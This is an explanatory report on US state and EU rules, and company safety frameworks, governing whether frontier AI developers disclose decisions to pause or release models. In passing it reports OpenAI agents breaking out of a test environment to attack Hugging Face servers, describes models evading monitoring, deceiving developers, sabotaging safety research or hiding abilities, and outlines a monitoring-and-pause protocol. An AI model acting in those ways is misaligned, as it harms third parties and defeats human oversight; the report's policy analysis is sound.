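# Disclosure rules for decisions to pause or release frontier AI models

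## The rules, whom they bind and what counts as a pause

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at the limit of what current systems can do. The few companies that train such models decide at several points whether to continue training a model, let their own staff use it, or release it to customers. A pause is a decision to stop or postpone any of these. In September 2025 California became the first American state with a law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the same template, and the European Union regulates the same models under its AI Act. The duties in these laws apply mostly to release, accidents and written company policies, so one has to check each duty to find out whether a company that stops a training run must tell anyone and give its reasons.

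The California legislature explained why it wanted compulsory disclosure in the opening findings of SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, includes the findings in full. The legislators reasoned that developers study the effects of their own models, and that giving outsiders access to more of that information would increase public trust. The major developers already publish safety policies voluntarily, but not all of them report in a way that is "consistent and sufficient", so the state needs mandatory and standardized reports. Prompt reports also let a government respond when a dangerous capability appears. This argument also supports disclosing a decision to stop. A company that halts a run because of something it saw in the model may have evidence of a danger that nobody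 else has, and a competitor with a similar model may soon encounter the same danger. The legislators did not extend their argument to such decisions. They wrote of incidents and "post-deployment impacts", and they wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier.

### Where a developer can stop

A model is first pretrained on a very large body of text and other data. Pretraining sets the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output. Lawmakers measure training in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations computers perform during all of training. A common approximation for pretraining is six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A model that uses one trillion parameters for each token and learns from 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in all three state laws.

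A developer can decide not to start pretraining, or can stop it partway. Engineers save copies of the weights at intervals (checkpoints), so they can stop a run and resume it later without losing much work. They also stop runs for reasons unrelated to danger, such as failed chips or unstable learning. A halt is therefore weak evidence of a safety concern until the developer explains it, and a rule that required developers to report every halt would mostly produce reports of hardware failures.

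Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The model acts during this stage, sometimes using software tools, so it can cause problems before training ends. The developer can stop the whole run, or drop one kind of task and continue with the others.

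Testing overlaps with both stages, since evaluators can examine a checkpoint as well as a finished model. SB 53 uses the word "deploy" for release, and its definition excludes access that a developer gives a third party mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Outside evaluators can therefore work on a model for months before any duty tied to release arises.

A company can use a new model internally while still testing it, even if it never releases the model. Staff write code with the model or use it for research, and the company may run it in automated systems that few people watch closely.

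Developers often release a model in steps, first to selected customers and later to the general public. Under the wording of SB 53, the first step counts as deployment, because a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use. The corresponding term in EU law is "placing on the market". A developer that publishes a model's weights for download cannot take the release back.

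Along this path there are five kinds of pause worth keeping apart.

- **A halted run** has begun and stopped. The company still has the partly trained model from the last checkpoint and can test it, use it or resume its training.
- **A postponed run** has not begun. There is no new model yet, only a plan and perhaps a data center waiting for it.
- **A model withheld from staff** exists, and the company keeps it from most employees and internal systems, perhaps with an exception for the people who test it.
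- **A delayed release** is one that the company still intends to make. If it never announced a date, an outsider has no way to tell the delay from an ordinary schedule.
- **A cancelled release** is one that the company has given up. It may go on using the model internally or use its outputs to train a successor.

A company can pause a model's training, internal use or release without pausing all three. It may halt reinforcement learning while its engineers keep working with last week's checkpoint, or cancel a release and continue to train the same model. Readers therefore learn little from an announcement that a company has "paused" a model unless they know which activity has stopped. Cancelling a release protects customers and the people they might harm, but it doesn't limit what the model could do inside the company.

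### Whom the four regimes bind

The three state laws share most of their definitions. All apply to developers of models above 10^26 FLOP and place the heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Governor Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill the legislature first passed applied to companies that spent $100 million or more on computing power, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the revised version as closer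 to California's law, with enforcement delayed until January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the third comprehensive state law of its kind and identifies its mandatory independent audit as new.

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. Under Article 51 of the Act as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and so falls under the strictest duties for such models, once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary 2025 Code of Practice, whose Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk, but the Act's duties bind them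 whether or not they have signed the Code.

The state entries in the table below follow the enacted California text, the amending bill in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the public act in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. California's starting date comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and Illinois's comes from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The European entries follow the EU AI Act as adopted.

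| Regime | Training compute | Revenue threshold | In force | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million a year for the heavier duties | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million a year for the heavier duties | 1 January 2027 | Attorney General; for missing registrations, an office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing or false registration |
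| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million a year for the heavier duties | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Attorney General; for missing registrations, the state's emergency management agency | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing or false registration |
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | More than 10^25 FLOP (presumption of systemic risk) | None | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

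The details of these definitions matter for a run that stops early. All three states count the compute used for reinforcement learning and other later training as well as for the original run. Suppose a company that has never built a model of this size plans to spend 8 × 10^25 FLOP on pretraining and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, but stops when pretraining ends. It has used less than 10^26 FLOP. In California and New York it can still be a "frontier developer", because the definition includes someone who has started the training and "intends to use" that much compute. The Illinois legislature left those words out, so the company's position there is less certain. In all three states it is harder to say whether the unfinished model is a "frontier model", since the definition refers to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 FLOP. A person who has "initiated the training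 of" a frontier model must, in some sense, already have one, but a lawyer could argue either side. For a company that has already trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, only the status of the unfinished model is in doubt. In the EU the same unfinished model would be at eight times the threshold.

A halted training run can also fall outside the rules because of where it took place. The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so it would not cover a model trained and tested wholly in other states and never released. It might cover that model if even one team of engineers worked on it in New York.

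A frontier developer with revenue below the $500 million threshold must still publish a basic report at release and report critical safety incidents, but the main penalty clauses in all three states apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with billions from investors but few sales would therefore have these duties without facing those fines.

The American maximum fines are small for the companies that face them. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue at which a developer first counts as large, and failing to register for a whole year in New York or Illinois would cost a developer $365,000 in daily penalties. Under the EU Act, a provider with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. Much of the pressure to comply with the state laws therefore has to come from publicity and the prospect of a lawsuit by an attorney general.

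No federal statute in the United States imposes duties of this kind as of 4 December 2026. When Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, his office presented it as filling a gap left by the federal government (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December that states were still acting "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation". In mid-November, federal bills proposed compulsory safety frameworks for frontier developers, but none had become law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

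The bill that bears most directly on the state laws is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July with the same 10^26 threshold. As introduced, it would have barred states from placing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a summary of a revised version, released on 19 November, that would leave more protective state laws in force. The full revised text was not yet public. Democrats won both houses in November's elections, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think it is unclear what form federal AI policy will take. The California legislature wrote SB 53 so that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

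### Four questions to ask of any disclosure duty

The legal mechanisms range from documents on a company's website to filings for investors. They can be compared by what event triggers the duty, who is told, what the developer must explain, and by when. Under SB 53, for example, a developer that makes a material change to its safety framework (the document in which it states how it manages catastrophic risks) must publish the new version and a justification on its website within 30 days.

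Whether a disclosure rule covers a pause tends to depend on what triggers the duty. If the duty begins with release, cancelling a release means it never applies, and a deadline counted from release never starts. This follows from a choice by California's legislators. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a means of full shutdown before the initial training of a covered model began. Its successor dropped those requirements and, as the Future of Privacy Forum puts it, "focuses on deployment-stage obligations". SB 1047 would not necessarily have made a company explain a halt, but it would have given the state some oversight of a model before any release.

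Disclosure of a pause can range from the bare fact that it happened to a full account of why. Investors and customers can use the bare fact, since a pause changes when a product arrives. A regulator or a rival laboratory needs the reason. Other laboratories should check their own models if a run stopped because the model had evaded its monitoring, but they need not if the budget ran out. The reason is usually also more sensitive, as it may reveal a weakness in the company's security or a capability that others could try to reproduce. Anyone who asks for "disclosure of pauses" should say whether they want the fact or the reason. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This limits what a developer may say about a pause but does not oblige it to announce one.

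The effect of a disclosure also depends on who receives it. A report to a government agency lets officials investigate and warn others, but the public may never learn of it. An analysis by the California Legislature lists, among the amendments made to SB 53 during its passage, the removal of risk assessments for internally used models from the public disclosure requirements. Summaries of these assessments now go confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state agency that also receives incident reports. Both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Legislators justified the exemption by saying that such reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That reason is strong when a report describes a security hole that is still open, but much weaker a year later. OES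 is due to publish an annual summary starting in January 2027, but it will cover only critical safety incidents, in anonymized and aggregated form. Even if a halted run had involved such an incident, readers could not expect to learn from the summary which company had stopped.

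## Published safety frameworks and what they say about stopping

If a company has a rule about when to stop training a model, it is most likely to be in the company's safety framework, which lists the capabilities the company treats as dangerous and describes what it does when a model acquires them. SB 53 lets large frontier developers decide what rules to put in their frameworks, but requires them to publish the frameworks, follow them, and explain any changes.

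### What SB 53 makes a developer write down

Section 22757.12(a) of the enacted text, as AGORA reproduces it, lists ten subjects that a framework must cover. A developer must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests for them, applies safeguards in response, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights from theft, and handles critical safety incidents. The framework must also cover the technical standards the developer draws on, its internal governance, how it revises the framework, and the catastrophic risks of using its models internally, such as a model getting around oversight.

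The remaining subject bears most directly on pauses. The developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or to use it "extensively" inside the company. The legislators thus assumed that a company makes a decision at these two points and considers evidence of risk when it does. They set no level of risk at which the company must decide against release or internal use, and they did not mention the decision to begin or continue a training run. A company could satisfy this item by describing a committee that reads the test results before each release and can approve the release whatever they show.

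The statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing and storing a model as well as from releasing it, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A developer can therefore include a rule about halting training among its safeguards, but doesn't have to.

That choice has legal consequences, because a large frontier developer must also comply with its own framework. Suppose a company writes that it will stop a training run if the model can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, and that it will resume only after installing certain safeguards. If a test halfway through a run shows that the model can do this, the company must stop or break the law, but nothing in the section obliges it to tell anyone that it has stopped. A rival whose framework has no such rule can lawfully keep training a similar model.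 The duty to comply therefore makes it riskier to promise firmly to stop, and gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer "we may consider a delay" to "we will stop".

The company could also rewrite the rule. Subdivision (b) requires it to review its framework at least once a year and to publish and justify any material change within 30 days of making it. As the statute is worded, the company could delete its stopping rule on the day of the test, keep training and explain the change a month later. The statute does not define "material" or set a standard for the justification, so "our competitors have no such rule" might be enough. Oddly, a developer must explain itself to the public if it abandons a promise to stop, but not if it keeps the promise and stops.

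Subdivision (e), which bans materially false or misleading statements, also covers statements that a company had no duty to make. All frontier developers must avoid misleading people about catastrophic risk from their models and how they manage it, and large ones also about whether they have followed their framework. A company that stopped a training run because the model disabled its monitoring would probably break this rule if it blamed a chip shortage. "We have paused training to make improvements" is harder to classify, and silence is lawful. A cautious lawyer might conclude that a vague announcement is riskier than none, so the rule could slightly discourage voluntary disclosure. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces that effect, since it protects a company that gives its best understanding at the time and later turns out to be wrong.

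Subdivision (f) lets a developer redact material when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. A company might argue that the exact test score at which it would halt a run is a trade secret. Readers would then know that a stopping rule exists but not what score triggers it. An investigator could later use the stored copy to check whether the company had followed the rule.

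### New York, Illinois and the EU Code

New York's rules will be much the same. According to the National Law Review's compliance guide, *New York RAISE Act*, large developers must implement and follow their frameworks, publish material changes with a justification within 30 days, and keep unredacted information for five years. The Attorney General can seek penalties from a developer that does not follow its own framework, and announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. Private parties cannot sue under the Act. The guide advises developers to put someone in charge of each commitment and to keep evidence of how risk assessments informed their decisions. A company that took this advice would have a written record of why it stopped a training run, and the state could seek that record in an investigation.

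Illinois will also require a framework, along with an independent audit. An auditor checking a company's conduct against its framework might find a halted training run in the internal records. At least one outsider would then know about the halt, but only afterward. If the company had promised nothing about halts, the auditor would have little to check.

The EU Code of Practice goes further on the decision to pause or release a model. Commitment 1 of its Safety and Security chapter requires each signatory to write a framework describing its risk assessments and safeguards, its criteria for accepting a risk, and the points in a model's life when it will run lighter tests between full assessments. The signatory must also state whether outside bodies, including governments, influence its decisions to proceed, and by what process. It must record changes to the framework, and the reasons for them,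 in a changelog. It must send the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it, but must publish a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

Commitment 4 contains the stopping rule that the California legislature left out. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or the company can foresee that they soon will be, it must reduce them before proceeding. Depending on the case, it withholds the model from the market, restricts it or withdraws it, adds safeguards, and then repeats the assessment. Because the measure covers development, it applies even to a training run that nobody outside the company knows about.

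Two things limit what outsiders gain from this. Under Measure 4.1 the signatory writes its own acceptance criteria, so a company with lenient criteria will rarely have to stop. Measure 4.2 also has no notice requirement of its own. The AI Office can read the criteria in the framework, but if a company applies them and halts a run, the Office has to learn of it some other way, such as from a later Model Report. The EU's nearest equivalent to California's rule on false statements is Article 101 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission fine a provider for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request, so it is useful only once an official knows what to ask.

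Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains Measure 4.2. Meta declined to sign, so it hasn't accepted that measure as its way of complying with the Act.

### What Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI promise

Companies wrote safety frameworks before any law required them, and many of the early ones dealt with stopping. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compared companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements it lists include a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the company can put suitable safeguards in place. The companies' wording varies a good deal, and they revise it often, so the date of each version matters.

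Meta made one of the plainest promises to stop in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. If a model reached the "critical" level of risk and Meta could not mitigate that risk, it would stop development and limit access to a small number of experts. At the lower "high" level, it promised only not to release the model. It would take the accompanying security measures only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Meta left the judgment to its own reviewers and leadership, and it did not commit to announcing a decision to stop.

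Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, named putting development on hold as one possible response if a model reached a danger threshold before safeguards were ready. In the third version, of September 2025, the main control is approval before use. Once a model reaches a "critical capability level", staff write a safety case, an argument with evidence that the risks are low enough, and a corporate governance body must find it adequate before general release. The company extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Google DeepMind also "aims" to share relevant information with the appropriate government authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. This applies whether or not the company has paused development or release, which makes it more useful to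 a government than a bare notice of a pause. But sharing the information is only an aim, and the company decides whether the risk is material.

xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 mostly concerns systems that are already running. To release a model, xAI wanted it to lie in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. It assigned "risk owners" to particular dangers. If it determined that letting a system continue to run would materially and unjustifiably raise the likelihood of a catastrophe, it would shut the system down temporarily, and if it learned of an imminent threat it would notify law enforcement. A shutdown rule of this kind could in principle catch a model that is acting during reinforcement learning. It gives little guidance about a model that has become more capable than expected but has done nothing wrong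 yet.

### OpenAI's two frameworks and the changes after July 2026

OpenAI's stopping rule is in its *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025. The framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches the Critical level also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, and the framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified which safeguards would be adequate. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions.

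Critics objected to an exception in this version. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One of the conditions OpenAI set for using the exception was that it would publicly acknowledge lowering its requirements, but it made no similar promise to announce a halt at the Critical level.

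For legal purposes, OpenAI relies on a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is both its declared safety framework under SB 53 and the public summary that the EU Code calls for. Its coverage is narrower, applying to models that OpenAI has released and "in some cases" to models in internal use, where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not release the model until it has added enough safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company may approve the model for continued development and internal use, and it documents why, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. This implies that OpenAI could refuse to continue development, but the framework doesn't describe what happens then. The company does not promise in the document to announce a halt. For incidents, it commits to analyzing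 whether it has a duty to report and whether other outreach is advisable.

The same document has a more definite procedure for amending it. OpenAI's lawyers run the process, and material updates go to the board committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for the EU. OpenAI then publishes the changes and its reasons for them within 30 days, as SB 53 requires.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, posted on 18 August, linked the company's new safeguards to that attack and to preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI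 had also begun to rewrite the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a new safeguard that sets a time limit for deciding whether to stop. Automated classifiers monitor each token the model produces and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, which check for unauthorized access, data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. Alerts about likely violations of a critical security boundary go to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule covers all reinforcement learning and testing with software tools for models at least as capable as Sol,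 an earlier OpenAI model. Since August, it has also covered all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

This rule is much more specific than anything in the published frameworks. It names an event and a deadline, and makes stopping the default when staff are unsure. Under this rule, a duty to report every halt would cover false alarms as well as hardware failures, since a sensitive alarm may stop work for an hour and turn out to be a mistake.

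On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explained that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The designation triggered the rule about development safeguards, and OpenAI itself judged whether its safeguards were sufficient.

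OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September, proposed a stricter condition for training. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, as used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal, and said OpenAI was still writing a framework to codify the practice. Most frameworks let training continue unless there is a reason to stop, but under such a rule a company would have to justify continuing. The documentation would also record why a run had not gone ahead, but someone outside the company would need a right to read it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, describes safety reviews before each stage from research to release, again with roles for the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee.

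### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the best-known promise to stop. In the first version, published in September 2023, the company promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. The policy defined ascending AI Safety Levels, each with requirements for security and for safeguards against misuse.

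The second version of Anthropic's framework, published in October 2024, turned this into a procedure. Anthropic would test whether a model had reached a capability threshold that required the next level of protection. If the protections were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance. If interim measures were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, in the case of a security failure, delete its weights. The company would also compare any model still in pretraining with the one that had caused the concern. If the new model was at least as capable, Anthropic would pause its training until the required security was in place. Anthropic also promised to notify a US government entity if a model needed more than the second level of protection, so a government would at least have known that a pause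 could become necessary.

The third version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the general pledge. Semafor and Transformer reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company still committed to delaying development when it had such a lead and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It divided the policy into measures it would take alone and measures it recommended for the whole industry. It also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which set goals for its safety work, and periodic Risk Reports on its models.

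Anthropic published its reasons along with the new text. The main one was that if a careful developer stops while less careful ones continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic also wrote that its tests had not produced the clear answers that the policy assumed. For instance, a model could do well on quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge without good evidence that it would help someone build a weapon. Governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped when it wrote the policy in 2023, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Finally, a single company might be unable to meet the security requirements for the highest levels, since defending against the most capable states would probably require government help.

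The competition argument has some merit. A company that stops alone loses its position and may delay a dangerous capability elsewhere by only a few months. But rivals existed in 2023 too, and a promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company. The new condition is also hard for outsiders to check, because "significant lead" depends on Anthropic's estimate of other companies' unreleased models. Anthropic's point about unclear tests could also support more caution, since a company may be unable to tell whether a model is dangerous.

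The argument also applies to stopping much more than to disclosure. Anthropic could continue training to keep up with a rival and still tell a government that its old policy would have required a halt. That might reveal something about its capabilities, but it wouldn't put a less careful developer ahead. A company that thinks pausing alone is futile has, if anything, more reason to want governments to know when a pause would have been justified, because only governments could make every developer stop.

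Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called a pause infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states might get ahead, but he has also promised to stop if the company could no longer build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, who discusses these statements in his newsletter thezvi, sees no explanation of why Anthropic would recognize that moment or why it would then stop. The 2024 procedure included tests for recognizing it, though Anthropic later found them inadequate.

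### Why Anthropic wrote a separate document for SB 53

SB 53 did not require Anthropic to justify this change, because the Responsible Scaling Policy isn't the company's framework under that law. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the risk that a model sabotages its developer's work or escapes control. Anthropic said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect its view of best practice, even where that went beyond or differed from the law. SB 53's duty to comply and its 30-day rule apply to the Frontier Compliance Framework. If Anthropic had named the Responsible Scaling Policy as its statutory framework, removing the pledge would almost certainly have been a material modification,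 and publishing its reasons, which Anthropic did voluntarily, would have been compulsory.

Discussing Amodei's proposal for compulsory risk assessments, Mowshowitz takes the arrangement as evidence of how companies will treat any legal reporting duty. In his view, Anthropic has shown that it will write one submission for the law and another "for real". He values the voluntary risk reports published by Anthropic and OpenAI, which often reveal embarrassing or alarming facts, but he thinks a company could satisfy a legal requirement with a document that reveals very little.

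There is a reasonable case for keeping two documents. A company that faces penalties for breaking its framework will write it cautiously, and a separate policy lets it set more ambitious goals that it may miss. The legal definitions are also awkward for internal use. When OpenAI announced its legal framework, it kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI says in the legal document that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on a compute threshold, so it can cover a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

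For pauses, however, Mowshowitz's criticism holds up well. Both companies have put their most specific stopping rules in voluntary documents. A company can break those rules without breaching its duty to follow its statutory framework, and can change them without having to justify the change under the 30-day rule. OpenAI's two documents may not be fully separate, because its statutory framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company governs releases. Rewriting that appendix arguably changes the statutory framework too. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to both the voluntary and the statutory documents.

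### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had broken its framework under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as a precaution as its first at the High level for cybersecurity. A few days later, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release violated the law because OpenAI had not applied the additional safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for such a model. Those safeguards were intended to prevent the model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

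OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal by itself over a long period. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. OpenAI had no definitive test for such autonomy, but it told Fortune that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it in proxy tests and that its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The company said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The Midas Project disputed OpenAI's reading of the framework.

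If the group is right, OpenAI's own rules required it to hold the model back until the safeguards were ready, and SB 53 made that a legal duty. Under OpenAI's reading, the release didn't need to wait. SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework. Its good-faith exception covers statements but not the duty to comply in subdivision (a), so an honest misreading might still be a violation. But a court may hesitate to penalize a company for breaking a promise that reasonable people read in two ways, and that reluctance would reward vague drafting.

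California's Department of Justice would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Fortune asked in February. No official finding on the complaint appears to have become public by 4 December 2026.

California has since sued OpenAI over a different matter, the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco on 16 November. In the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the legal grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both of which long predate SB 53. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory had found.

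Bonta also calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), and wants a judge to order changes to its practices and make it give up profits from them. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial. The conduct at issue took place during testing, before any release, and a claim of deception doesn't depend on which document contained the promise. If the court accepts that claim, developers could be liable for safety promises they had kept out of their statutory frameworks.

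## Reports that explain a release

A safety framework contains general rules, and a developer writes it before knowing what its next model can do. When the developer releases a model, it must also produce a document about that model. California requires this document to contain evidence about the model's risks. The EU Code of Practice also requires the developer's reasons for releasing the model, but those reasons go mainly to officials.

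### What California requires at release

Subdivision (c) of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the part of SB 53 that also contains the framework duty, requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report on its website by the time it releases a new frontier model. Every frontier developer must include seven items, most of which it could copy from its product page: the developer's web address, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, its output types, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

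A large frontier developer must also summarize the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow the framework for that model.

SB 53 doesn't require a company to justify releasing a model. Suppose a company finds that its model can help an amateur produce a dangerous pathogen, and releases it anyway. The company would have to summarize the test and the result, and say whether outsiders took part. It would not have to explain why it thought its safeguards were good enough, or why the benefits were worth the danger. The law also sets no level of risk above which a release is unlawful, so there is no legal standard the company could claim to have met.

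The last of the four summaries could include some of the company's reasoning. If a company's framework says that a committee must find the remaining risk acceptable before a release, the company would have to mention the committee's decision as one of the "steps taken". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for documenting why a risk is acceptable, so a summary of the steps might cover that document. But one sentence saying that the committee approved the release would probably satisfy the law. A company that promised no such review would have no committee decision to summarize.

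Earlier bills would have led companies to explain more. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that SB 53 dropped the testing disclosures and annual independent audits in its predecessor, SB 1047. In New York, the RAISE bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". That rule would have given companies good reason to record why they considered a risk reasonable, since they might have had to defend the judgment in court. The 2026 amendment brought the Act closer to California's law, which has no such standard. New York and Illinois will also require a public report at release, including a basic one from frontier developers below the revenue threshold. Once the Illinois audits begin in 2028, an auditor may be able to compare a company's public account of its tests with its internal records.

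SB 53 lets a developer put the required information in a larger document, such as a system card. The large developers were already publishing system cards, so this spares them from writing the same thing twice. But it also makes it hard for readers to tell which parts of a long card the law requires and which the company could drop next time. The statute encourages, but doesn't require, disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice.

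A developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a model. The developer's own framework describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so it has considerable control over when the duty applies. Subdivision (c) does not require a developer to correct a report on an unchanged model when later evidence contradicts the report. A developer also doesn't have to report when it withdraws a model from customers, because a withdrawal isn't a deployment.

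A second California law, the AI Training Data Transparency Act, applies at about the same point. According to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), it requires developers to post documentation about the data used to train generative AI systems that are publicly available to Californians. A frontier developer may have to publish both this documentation and a transparency report, but it doesn't have to publish either for a model that is never available outside the company.

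### The EU's Model Report

In Commitment 7 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories promise to write a Model Report for the AI Office before placing a model on the market. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text. Measure 7.2, "Reasons for proceeding", sets out the three-part requirement that SB 53 lacks.

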